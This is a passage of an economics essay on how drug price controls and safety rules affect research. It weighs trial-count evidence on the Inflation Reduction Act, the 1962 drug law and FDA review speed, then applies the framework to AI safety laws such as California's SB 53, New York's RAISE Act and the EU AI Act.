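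The three researchers then looked only at cancer drugs in *Early impact of the Inflation Reduction Act on small molecule vs biologic* (2025), using biologics as the comparison group. Small-molecule trials fell 45.3 percent and biologic trials 32.5 percent. The researchers estimated that the shorter wait before negotiation reduced small-molecule trials by 4.5 a month. They added ten more months of data in NPC's *Do Early Signals Persist?* (June 2026). Small-molecule trials were then down 40.7 percent and biologic trials 36.3 percent, and the estimated reduction from the shorter wait was 3.4 trials a month.

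The law also covers biologics, but later, so this comparison can measure only the effect of the shorter wait for small-molecule drugs. It also has the same problem with counts. There were more small-molecule trials than biologic trials before the law, so an equal percentage fall removes more small-molecule trials. The monthly averages in the table are calculated from the total number of trials and the percentage falls that NPC published.

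| Cancer trials | Data to August 2024 | Data to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small-molecule trials per month, before and after the law | 22.8 and 12.4 | 23.6 and 14.0 |
| Biologic trials per month, before and after the law | 16.2 and 10.9 | 17.1 and 10.9 |
| Extra loss of small-molecule trials per month, as NPC estimated it | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Extra loss per month if both had fallen by the biologics' percentage | 2.1 | 2.4 |
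| Shortfall of small-molecule trials after allowing for the biologics' percentage fall | 19% | 7% |

In the update, 2.4 of the 3.4 missing trials would have been missing even if the law had treated the two kinds of drug identically. The remaining shortfall of small-molecule trials is 7 percent, down from 19 percent a year earlier. If companies were gradually adjusting to the law, one would expect the shortfall to grow. Even 7 percent may be too high, because a company that moves a trial from a small-molecule drug to a biologic lowers one count and raises the other.

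The best evidence for NPC's argument comes from a shorter comparison, between the last year before the law and the year to August 2024, which avoids most of the disruption from the pandemic. Small-molecule cancer trials fell 43.6 percent, while biologic trials fell only 8.4 percent, a drop that could be chance. The first study also found that the 20 largest companies cut their trials more than smaller ones did (43 percent against 36 percent), although higher interest rates should have hurt the smaller companies more.

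NPC's method of identifying approved drugs probably exaggerates all of these declines. Trialtrove labels a drug as approved if it has approval on the day of the search, whatever its status when the trial began. A search in January 2025 would therefore include a 2015 trial of an experimental drug that won approval in 2023, but leave out a 2024 trial of one that will win approval in 2032. Drugs in older trials have had more time to win approval, so the count would be lower for recent years even if companies started the same number of trials every year.

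NPC's own numbers show how large this effect is. The January 2025 search found that the industry started an average of 135.8 trials a month between July 2014 and July 2022, and the March 2026 search found an average of 144.2 for the same months. The later search counted about 800 more trials for a period that had ended years earlier, probably in large part because more drugs had won approval in the meantime. NPC defends the method because it includes early work on additional uses, some of which companies begin before a drug's first approval. But future approvals will add the most trials to the most recent years, so the count for the years after the law is the least complete.

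Government-funded trials go through the same filter, so they can help correct for it. In the update, government-funded trials fell 28 percent and industry trials fell 37 percent, so industry started about 11 percent fewer trials than if it had followed the government trend. This figure is rough because only 13 government-funded trials started each month after the law, but it is a better estimate of the law's possible effect than the 37 percent drop.

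The cancer count also leaves out trials that test a small-molecule drug together with a biologic. Cancer trials fell 24 percent in NPC's first study, which includes these combinations, and 40 percent in the cancer study over the same months. The two samples differ in other small ways, but the gap suggests that combination trials became more common after the law. A company testing its pill alongside a biologic is still developing the pill.

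*The Inflation Reduction Act's Impact Upon Late-Stage R&D*, a May 2026 preprint from Vital Transformation, covers 1,148 trials of additional uses for 364 approved drugs. It reports a 35 percent fall in such trials for small-molecule cancer drugs and a 27 percent fall in first approvals of these drugs. The fall in approvals weakens the analysis, because any cancer drug first approved by 2025 was almost certainly in human trials before Congress passed the law, and companies rarely abandon a promising drug that late. Approvals so soon after the law are not evidence of its effect, whether they fall or reach a record, as they did in 2023. Some other cause reduced approvals, and it may have reduced the trials too.

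Long's 2026 study in the *Journal of Medical Economics* counted only trials that began after a drug's US approval, which avoids much of the problem with NPC's filter. According to NPC, the study also supports the concern about the law. A decline in later trials is therefore plausible, though not a 40 percent decline.

Policy writers usually quote only the larger numbers. A November 2025 commentary from ITIF cites a 70 percent fall in small-molecule investment, from an earlier draft of the Vital Transformation study, and the 45.3 percent fall in small-molecule cancer trials. It omits the 32.5 percent fall in biologic trials, which readers need in order to tell how much of the drop is specific to small molecules.

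### Trials across the whole industry

So-Yeon Kang of Georgetown University, who also took part in the investor interviews, published a study with two coauthors in the January 2026 issue of *Health Affairs*. They counted all industry-sponsored trials that began between 2015 and 2024, including those of unapproved drugs, so they didn't have to decide which drugs counted as approved. Kang said on the journal's podcast, *A Health Podyssey*, that trial starts rose until 2021, fluctuated during the pandemic and then returned to roughly their earlier level.

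Companies whose drugs Medicare had selected for negotiation did start fewer trials, but other companies started enough additional trials to make up the difference. Kang thinks selection removed uncertainty, so companies could include the lower price in their forecasts for the next two or three years and cut trials accordingly. Another explanation is that Medicare selects old drugs with very high sales, whose makers often lose their patents at about the same time. Such a company might cut trials even without a price negotiation. To separate the two explanations, a study would need to compare these companies with others that had similar patent losses but no selected drug.

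NPC objects that Kang's group counted trials worldwide, where many things besides an American law affect the total. The objection has some merit. According to ITIF, Chinese companies sponsored 30 percent of all new trials in 2024, and growth in Chinese trials could hide a decline among companies that mainly sell in the United States. But the objection applies equally to NPC's own sample, which includes drugs approved in any country.

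### Comparing the data with the forecasts

Philipson and Durie's inputs for the House bill implied 18.5 percent less research, with the full effect from the first year. In the data from Ledley's group, spending was about 8 percent higher after inflation in the first 18 months. Both can be right only if spending would otherwise have grown by a third in that time. If companies lose revenue in proportion to their Medicare share, the same inputs imply that the more Medicare-dependent company in Frank and Graham's comparison should have cut its research by 9 or 10 percent relative to the other, but it raised its research by about 8 percent. The large immediate fall did not happen, though the law as enacted is milder than the House bill and cuts may still come.

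CBO's forecast is much harder to test because it is so small. It implies that the more dependent company would spend about 0.8 percent less on research than the other, and one successful drug can change a company's budget by more than that. The effect on trials would also be small. In CBO's 2021 model, the immediate fall in phase 1 trials was half as large as the eventual loss of new drugs, so a long-run loss of about 1.6 percent of new drugs under the 2022 law implies 0.8 percent fewer phase 1 trials. Monthly trial counts in NPC's data vary so much that, even with three years of data and no other changes, a fall of less than about 6 percent would look like chance. A loss three times as large as CBO's would also look like chance, as would the near-zero loss that the Bentley group forecasts.

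The falls NPC reports are too large to fit any of the forecasts. A 2 percent revenue loss would cause a 37 percent fall in trials only if the elasticity were about 18, and Filson and colleagues put the likely range at 0.25 to 1.5. But a use added late in a drug's life loses a larger share of its revenue. Suppose a pill is approved for a new use at the start of its ninth year and faces generics after its thirteenth. The company gets one year at the full price and four at the negotiated price. If Medicare buys half of the pill's American sales and pays 40 percent less, the new use loses 16 percent of its American revenue. With an elasticity of 1.5, companies would then run up to 24 percent fewer trials of this kind. The average fall should be well below that, because many trials in NPC's count began much earlier in a drug's life. The 11 percent fall that remains after allowing for government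 trials is possible on these assumptions, but most of the other 26 points must have other causes.

CBO's model leaves out such trials, so its estimate of 13 fewer new drugs could be right even if patients also lost many new uses for existing drugs. Philipson and his coauthors expected 109 fewer new uses for small-molecule drugs over 20 years. The trial data so far neither confirm nor rule out a loss of that size.

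Any effect on approvals will take longer to appear. If a company decided against a phase 1 trial in 2023, its drug would usually have reached the market in the early or middle 2030s. Schulthess and colleagues expect the decline they found in early trials to reduce approvals within five or six years, because phases 2 and 3 take about 40 months each. New uses of approved drugs skip much of the early work, so a decline in new uses could appear in FDA records before the end of this decade.

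By then it will be harder to say which policy caused any change in drug research. The most-favored-nation order came in May 2025, and *Ten high-priority areas for health policy research in 2026-2027* lists the effect of such pricing on innovation among the questions that still need evidence. NPC ended its count in June 2025 partly to keep the new policies out of the data. Companies were therefore responding mainly to the 2022 law for less than three years, and researchers already have the trial records for nearly all of that period.

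## How a safety rule differs from a price cap

The forecasts and trial counts for the 2022 law concern companies that expect to earn less from each sale. A safety rule, the kind of regulation most often proposed for AI, affects a company's research decisions in several ways, one of which can make research more attractive.

### Where each rule enters the company's decision

In Nordhaus's model, a company picks the research spending $I$ that leaves it with the largest gain. Two additions make room for safety rules:

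$$\text{gain} = \frac{p(I)\,\pi}{(1+r)^T} - \varphi(I) - F$$

As before, $p(I)$ is the chance that the product reaches the market, $\pi$ is the profit if it does, $r$ is the discount rate and $\varphi(I)$ is the cost of the research. $T$ is the number of years until the profit arrives, and $F$ is a fixed cost that the company pays regardless of how much research it does.

A price cap lowers the profit $\pi$, while a safety rule can also change almost everything else. Tests and paperwork raise $F$, waiting for approval lengthens $T$, and the possibility of rejection lowers $p$. A safety rule can raise $\pi$ because buyers may pay more for a product that an independent body has checked, or lower it because a regulator may limit the product's uses or what the company can claim for it.

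A fixed cost stops weak projects but doesn't change research spending on strong ones, while a price cap reduces spending on every project it covers. In the earlier example, a success brought a discounted profit of $1 billion, and the company did best by spending $25 million on research for a 5 percent chance of success, which left an expected gain of $25 million. If a safety rule adds a fixed cost of $10 million, the gain falls to $15 million, but the company still spends $25 million on research, because spending less would not reduce the fixed cost. If the rule costs $30 million, the company drops the project. A price cap that takes 10 percent of the profit costs the company only about $5 million, yet it cuts research spending by 19 percent. A fixed cost can also reduce research spending at a company short of cash, which must replace the money it spends on compliance with more expensive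 money from investors.

The two kinds of rule also burden different companies. Medicare negotiates prices only for its best-selling drugs, whereas a required $10 million safety test costs the same for a product with $20 million in sales as for one with $20 billion.

### Converting a compliance cost into a revenue loss

The elasticities of 0.25 to 1.5 don't apply to a compliance cost measured as a share of the company's sales. For a company with $10 billion in sales, $10 million of testing is 0.1 percent of sales, so the predicted effect would be close to zero. But if the product cost only $20 million to develop, the testing adds 50 percent to its development cost.

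The right comparison is with the project's own cost. Suppose a company starts any project whose expected revenue exceeds its expected cost $C$, as in CBO's model. A rule that adds $F$ raises the revenue a project needs to $C + F$. A price cap that takes a share $s$ of revenue raises it to $C/(1-s)$. The two rules are equally discouraging when

$$s = \frac{F}{C+F}$$

Suppose an AI developer spends $100 million now on a project with an even chance of producing something worth testing in two years. The tests would then cost $12.1 million, which is $10 million in today's money at a discount rate of 10 percent. Because the company has only a 50 percent chance of paying for them, they raise the project's expected cost by $5 million, to $105 million. This is equivalent to losing 5/105, or 4.8 percent, of revenue, and implies 1 to 7 percent fewer products. For a $10 million project, the same tests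 are equivalent to losing a third of revenue.

If the rule also delays the product's release by six months, discounted revenue falls by another 4.7 percent, bringing the total reduction for the larger project to about 9 percent. If buyers trust the tested product more and buy 5 percent more of it, the gain roughly offsets the cost of the tests.

The conversion is approximate because the elasticities come mostly from changes in the size of drug markets, which affect every product in a class in proportion to its sales. But a fixed cost matters most for small projects, and more small projects than large ones may be close to break-even. If so, the conversion understates the number of products lost, though not necessarily their value.

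### Who gains and who pays

When a price cap lowers the price of a sale that would have happened anyway, the buyer gains what the seller loses. Society loses only through the products that disappear. Money spent on safety tests pays for laboratories and staff, so it is a cost to society, and the rule has to prevent enough harm to justify it.

Companies often don't have to pay for all the harm they cause, so without a rule they have less reason to prevent it. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models much as the government approves aircraft. Seidman's 1977 essay on drug regulation, *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, explains why the market did not solve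 the problem. Doctors chose the drugs but didn't take them, and they relied on what manufacturers told them. Manufacturers had little reason to be accurate, and patients had difficulty suing them.

Even when victims can sue, a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a product would bring a profit of $50 million but has a 1 percent chance of doing $10 billion of damage to strangers. The expected damage is $100 million. If the company has $500 million in assets, its expected loss from lawsuits is at most $5 million, so it goes ahead. A safety rule that stops the product means one fewer new product, but society is better off unless buyers would have gained more than $50 million from it. A safety rule is meant to stop some products, whereas a price cap causes a loss whenever it stops a drug that would have helped patients.

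### The 1962 drug law

Drug approval is a closer precedent for AI safety rules than price controls are, and economists have argued about its cost for over fifty years. From 1938, American drug companies had to submit evidence that a drug was safe, and they could sell it if the FDA didn't object within sixty days. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects, mostly in other countries. The FDA had kept it off the American market, but a drug company had given doctors 2.5 million "experimental" tablets, and about 20,000 Americans took them. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug works, gave the FDA control over human trials and ended automatic approval. Seidman illustrates the growth in paperwork with the company Parke-Davis, which submitted 73 pages for a cough medicine in 1948 and about 72,000 for an anesthetic in 1968.

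The number of drugs with a new active ingredient fell from an average of 42 a year between 1951 and 1962 to 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. In a 1973 study, the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman blamed the 1962 law for the entire fall. He estimated how the number of new drugs up to 1962 had followed earlier growth in prescriptions and in spending on doctors, then used that relationship to predict how many would have appeared without the law. By his estimate, patients gained about $100 million a year by buying fewer useless drugs. They lost $300 million to $400 million a year from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million from weaker competition, for a net loss of $250 million to $350 million a year.

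Peltzman's estimate of the gain assumes that if many drugs were useless, doctors would find out and demand for them would fall within four years. Demand hardly fell, so he concluded that there had been little waste. But Seidman points out that doctors rarely learn much from experience without controlled experiments, so useless drugs could have kept selling. Expert ratings are better evidence for Peltzman's conclusion, since they suggested that fewer than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after the law.

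In 1973, Peltzman defended his study before a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Gaylord Nelson, told him that his case collapsed unless he could name one valuable drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman replied that he was not a pharmacologist and that his argument was partly about drugs that companies had never developed. That was a fair answer, but it meant that nobody could check his claim one drug at a time.

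The more serious objection is that Peltzman attributed everything his model couldn't explain to the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), listed other possible causes. Companies might have already made the easiest discoveries in the 1950s, thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious whatever Congress did, and better toxicology might have made testing more expensive. All of these would also have affected Britain, which did not require proof that drugs work until 1971, so the three economists used it for comparison.

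Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. After allowing for the British trend, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the law had multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3. By that estimate, the law caused more than a third of the total increase, and other causes may account for much of the rest. The comparison is fragile because they had British figures for only two years before 1962. The estimate may also be too low. Regulation probably caused part of the British decline, since Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963 and British companies also sold drugs in America.

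The conversion formula gives a rough check on Peltzman's explanation. Raising the cost of a drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 is like losing 44 to 57 percent of revenue. With an elasticity of 0.5, a cost increase of that size would have removed a quarter to a third of new drugs. For the law to have removed 62 percent, as Peltzman's explanation requires, the elasticity would have to be between 1.2 and 1.6, which is near the top of the usual range or just above it. The law probably caused a large part of the fall, but not all of it.

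The fall was also faster than a price control could have produced. The average had already fallen to 17 a year in 1963–66, although companies had started work on those drugs before the law passed. A price control rarely stops a drug that is nearly finished, but a regulator can reject or delay it.

Some of the delay came from how the FDA applied the law. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, which Seidman traces to a single official with the power to block them. William Wardell, a pharmacologist who had shown that many useful drugs reached British patients first, told Congress in 1974 that the agency had improved markedly, even though the law had not changed.

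### What faster or slower review is worth

A 1992 law makes it possible to test the effect of review speed alone. Companies agreed to pay fees when they submitted drugs, and in return the FDA had to meet review deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews were worth $14 billion to $31 billion, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimated a loss of at most 56,000 life-years from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. They call this an extreme upper bound because it attributes every withdrawal to faster review and assumes that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

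The two figures are less comparable than they look. The life-years gained are the dollar gain divided by $100,000, and $7 billion to $11 billion of that gain went to drug companies. If only the consumers' $7 billion to $20 billion counts, the gain is 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, still more than the loss. The upper bound on the loss also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, so the total harm could be higher. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) had earlier estimated the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The gain from faster review exceeds the loss in both estimates, but the margin ranges from narrow to very wide.

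These results favor doing the same review sooner, but they don't show that drugs need less testing. Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021) adds that quick approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits because it improved health and changed the course of the whole economy. Mulligan also argues that a strict approval rule can increase risk, because people who can't get an approved treatment turn to others that the FDA doesn't regulate.

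In its July 2025 letter, CBO considered the opposite change, a review that takes nine months longer. The table compares this delay with the cut in research grants from the same letter and with the 2022 price law.

| Change | Fewer new drugs, by decade | Over 30 years | How it enters CBO's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 price law | 1, 5, 7 | 13 | Lower expected revenue |
| Nine-month longer review | 3, 10, 10 | 23 | Higher development cost |
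| 10 percent cut in NIH grants for outside preclinical research | 1, 9, 20 | 30 | Fewer candidates to test |

A delay raises the cost of developing a drug because the company waits longer for a return on money it has already spent. At the 8.6 percent annual rate that CBO uses, a nine-month delay adds 6.4 percent to that cost, which is equivalent to losing 6 percent of revenue. CBO expects 2 percent fewer new drugs in the long run, which implies an elasticity of new drugs to revenue of about 0.33, near the bottom of the usual range. With an elasticity of 1.5, the loss would be about 9 percent.

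Delay also shortens the time a company can sell its drug without competition from copies, an effect CBO left out. For a drug that would have had twelve such years with equal sales, losing the last nine months cuts discounted revenue by just under 4 percent. American law restores some of the patent time lost to review, so the true loss is often smaller. Counting the full loss would raise CBO's figure from 2 percent to about 3 percent.

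Patients also lose by waiting for the drugs that do arrive. In the first year, only three months' worth of drugs would be approved, about 11 instead of 44. After that, the yearly number would recover, apart from the drugs that companies no longer develop, but each drug would arrive nine months late. For each year's 44 drugs, the delay adds up to 33 years of lost use, while one drug that never appears might mean thirty. By this rough estimate, the wait does about as much harm as the missing drugs, so a forecast that counts only missing drugs would leave out about half the harm.

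### Relaxing the rules for medical devices

Rules for medical devices provide a more recent test than the 1962 law. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and sometimes moves a type of device to a less strict class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared types of device that the FDA moved with similar ones it didn't. A device in the strictest class usually needs clinical evidence, and companies report spending an average of $75 million on the process. For devices in the middle class, they spend $24 million and wait about ten months.

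When devices moved from the strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and submissions of new devices rose by 140 to 315 percent, from low starting numbers. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier version of the study, gives the increases as 15 more patents a year on a base of 8, and 2.3 more new devices on a base of 0.5. Companies with the least experience of the FDA increased their submissions by about 850 percent and the most experienced by about 50 percent, as one would expect from removing a fixed cost.

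Serious injuries did not change consistently after these moves, though one estimate suggests that hospitalizations rose. After moves from the middle class to the lowest, hospitalizations fell by 61 to 71 percent. Rogers attributes this to lawsuits, in which manufacturers in the lowest class could no longer defend themselves by saying they had complied with the FDA's rules. Safety improved more at large companies, which have more to lose, than at small ones, which can escape part of a large judgment through bankruptcy.

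The FDA relaxed the rules for these devices partly because it already understood their risks, so the results don't apply to new kinds of product. Rogers found that relaxing the strictest rules tended to make device types safer only if they had been around for about thirty years, and may have raised the risk for younger ones. Today's general-purpose AI systems are much younger than that.

### How AI developers resemble drug companies

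*Certified Safe* proposes requiring developers to get permission before training any model above a certain size, and to show that it passes agreed tests before releasing it. This resembles drug approval, but regulators would find it harder to decide what a developer has to prove. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, notes that drug trials test whether a drug works for a stated purpose, while developers of general-purpose AI rarely make claims that specific.

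Harm from AI also falls more often on people who didn't choose the product, such as job applicants whom an employer screens with it. Those people can't punish the developer by buying something else. A safety rule can therefore prevent more harm than it could if only customers were at risk, but it is less likely to pay for itself by increasing sales.

Drug research gives some indication of how AI research would respond to a rule, though nearly everything that follows is inferred from drug companies' behavior. The response depends largely on who pays for the research. Many AI developers rely on investors, as small biotechnology companies do, so a rule that only reduces this year's sales should affect their research less than a large drug company's. But investors care about profits many years ahead and can quickly move their money to another industry, so a rule that lowers those expected profits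 or makes them less certain could affect investor-funded research more. Google and other large companies can pay for AI research from sales of other products, which makes that research less sensitive to both kinds of rule.

High barriers to entry should make research less sensitive to the cost of a safety rule. According to *Certified Safe*, training a leading model cost over $100 million in 2024, and on the trend at the time it would reach $1 billion by 2027. A $10 million test is equivalent to a 9 percent revenue loss for a $100 million project, but only 1 percent for a $1 billion one. As with drugs, companies behind high barriers may also earn more than they need to justify their research, in which case a modest rule would not stop any of it. They lose that protection if they compete so hard on price that they have no profits to spare. Smaller companies that build products on other developers'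 models face much lower barriers and have much smaller budgets, so a fixed cost would discourage more of them.

Rivalry makes research less sensitive to a rule that covers every competitor, at least if the rule imposes a fixed cost. Suppose a developer earns $3 billion a year if it keeps up with its rivals and $1 billion if it falls behind, so keeping up is worth $2 billion a year. If a safety rule costs every developer $200 million a year wherever it ranks, keeping up is still worth $2 billion. A price cap that takes 20 percent of revenue reduces that to $1.6 billion. A rule that covers only some competitors can push a company behind its rivals, which makes research more sensitive to the rule. Rivalry also strengthens the case for a common rule, because a company under pressure may skimp on safety to release its product sooner.

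The return on AI research is much more sensitive to delay than the return on drug research because AI products improve so quickly. A drug can sell for more than a decade before copies arrive, so a nine-month wait costs perhaps a tenth of its discounted revenue. If a successor replaces an AI model after eighteen months, the same wait costs half of the model's revenue. But if the rule delays rivals' models equally, the successor also arrives nine months later, and the developer keeps its full eighteen months of sales. A two-week review costs less than 3 percent of the revenue even if rivals don't have to wait.

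Short product lives also make AI research less sensitive to rules that start late. A price control that began nine years after release, as Medicare's does for pills, would not affect a model that nobody uses after two years. If an AI rule did prevent new products, the drop in releases should appear within a year or two, not in the 2030s.

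## Forecasts and measured effects of rules on AI and software firms

The American state laws on advanced AI require the largest developers to write and publish safety plans and report serious accidents. None makes a developer wait for approval. If these laws reduce the number of new products, they do so by raising companies' expenses or by making investors expect stricter laws later. The numbers critics cite mostly concern other rules, especially the EU's requirements for high-risk AI, which companies do not yet have to follow, and its privacy law, which took effect in 2018.

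### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law covers general-purpose models that took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. The full duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

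*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires these large developers to publish a framework for measuring and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law counts only certain causes, such as expert help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack, or a model that escapes its developer's control. When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It normally reports to the state every three months on the risks of using its models internally. A smaller company that trains such a model only has to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and report accidents.

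In the model of a company's decision, these duties mainly raise the fixed cost $F$. The developer can publish its report on the day it releases the AI system, so the law adds no waiting time, and no official can reject the system.

New York's RAISE Act was tougher before lawmakers adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a similar law, SB 315, which adds a yearly independent audit. The audits start in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier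 AI*.

| | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside evaluation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | $1 million, then $3 million |
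| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | August 2025 | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Expected under a voluntary code, with exceptions | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40 percent of the US AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. Few developers would give up that much of the market to avoid paperwork, so the laws work almost like national ones.

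The rules cover only a handful of companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models had passed $10^{26}$ operations by May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The real number is probably higher, because several leading developers don't publish how much computing power they use.

### What the EU requires

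The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models and particular uses of AI. Since August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft and attack, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, though that number is under review. Epoch AI's list has about fifteen models between the two thresholds, so the EU's systemic-risk duties cover several times as many models as California's rules do.

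The Commission's AI Office could not enforce these duties for the first year. It gained full powers to investigate and fine companies on August 2, 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on the same day, but governments and the European Parliament postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The postponement became law on July 27, days before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

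### Attempts to override the states

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11 telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). States could also lose some federal money under the order. The order can't repeal state laws, and Illinois passed an AI law seven months later.

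Two drafts in Congress would replace state rules with federal ones. One, proposed in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

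The Senate draft is stricter. Negotiators want developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The senators had not published a text by mid-September. If developers expected the government to block one model in twenty, their expected revenue would fall by 5 percent, probably a much larger effect than that of SB 53's paperwork. But the bill is meant to stop some models, so not all blocked models should count as forgone benefits.

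Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but thinks a federal standard is now possible. A developer planning several years ahead therefore can't assume today's light rules will last.

### The €31 billion forecast

In July 2021, three months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation published the most quoted forecast of what AI rules cost. He predicted that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. The center is affiliated with ITIF, a think tank that has technology companies among its donors and also opposes the 2022 drug price law.

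Mueller relied on a study for the Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, that estimated compliance would add about 17 percent to the cost of an AI system. Three people who worked on the study, Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, objected that September in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* that Mueller had applied the 17 percent to all AI investment, although most of the requirements apply only to high-risk systems. The percentage also assumes that a company does none of the required work already, but many companies test and document their software anyway.

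Correcting for the first objection alone removes most of the €31 billion. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to count as high-risk. If spending is spread evenly across systems, the cost falls to €1.6–4.7 billion. If companies already do half of the required work, the remaining cost is halved.

If rules add a cost $F$ to a project that originally cost $C$, the effect is equivalent to taking a share $F/(C+F)$ of its revenue. Adding 17 percent to a project's cost is therefore equivalent to taking 14.5 percent of its revenue. If AI development responds to revenue as drug development does, with an elasticity of 0.25 to 1.5, companies would develop 4 to 22 percent fewer high-risk systems, or 0.2 to 3.3 percent fewer AI systems overall. Mueller's fall of almost 20 percent would be possible only if every system were high-risk and the elasticity were about 1.4, near the top of the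 range.

Mueller also warned that a small business with €10 million in sales could pay up to €400,000 to use one high-risk system and lose 40 percent of its profit. Most of that would be the one-time expense of setting up a new quality management system, and many makers of medical devices and machinery already have such a system. The warning is still sounder than the rest of the forecast, because a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue.

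The five years Mueller's forecast covered ended in mid-2026, and the high-risk rules had still not started. Companies had spent some money preparing for them, but the law had not yet required any of the spending that makes up most of his total. He was wrong about timing as well as size, like the forecasters who assumed a drug law would take full effect in its first year.

The CEPS study also had an interested sponsor, the Commission, which wanted the law to pass. The study's 17 percent figure is still fairly high, and critics of the law used it.

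### What the state laws are likely to cost

Critics of the state laws have mostly described the costs without measuring them. *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that SB 53's reports could expose trade secrets and impose heavy compliance burdens. The law partly addresses this objection by letting companies remove trade secrets from what they publish if they explain the kind of information they removed.

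Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* expects a smaller burden because much of SB 53 requires what major companies already say they do. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for such a fast-changing technology, though AEI is a conservative think tank that often opposes regulation. But companies don't always do what they say. CSIS cites a 2025 safety index in which only three of seven developers reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Complying properly would cost the other four more than Brookings implies, and it would also prevent more harm.

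A rough calculation with assumed costs shows how much the burden of compliance depends on a company's size. If complying with SB 53 takes the time of 30 people who each cost $500,000 a year, it costs $15 million a year.

| Company's yearly research budget | Equivalent loss of revenue | Fewer new products, at elasticities of 0.25 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.3% | 0.1% to 0.4% |
| $400 million | 3.6% | 0.9% to 5.4% |
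| $400 million, with two thirds of the work already done | 1.2% | 0.3% to 1.9% |

Even if the true cost were three times as high, it would barely affect the largest developers, though it might noticeably affect a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue. The elasticities are also uncertain, since nobody has estimated one for AI developers.

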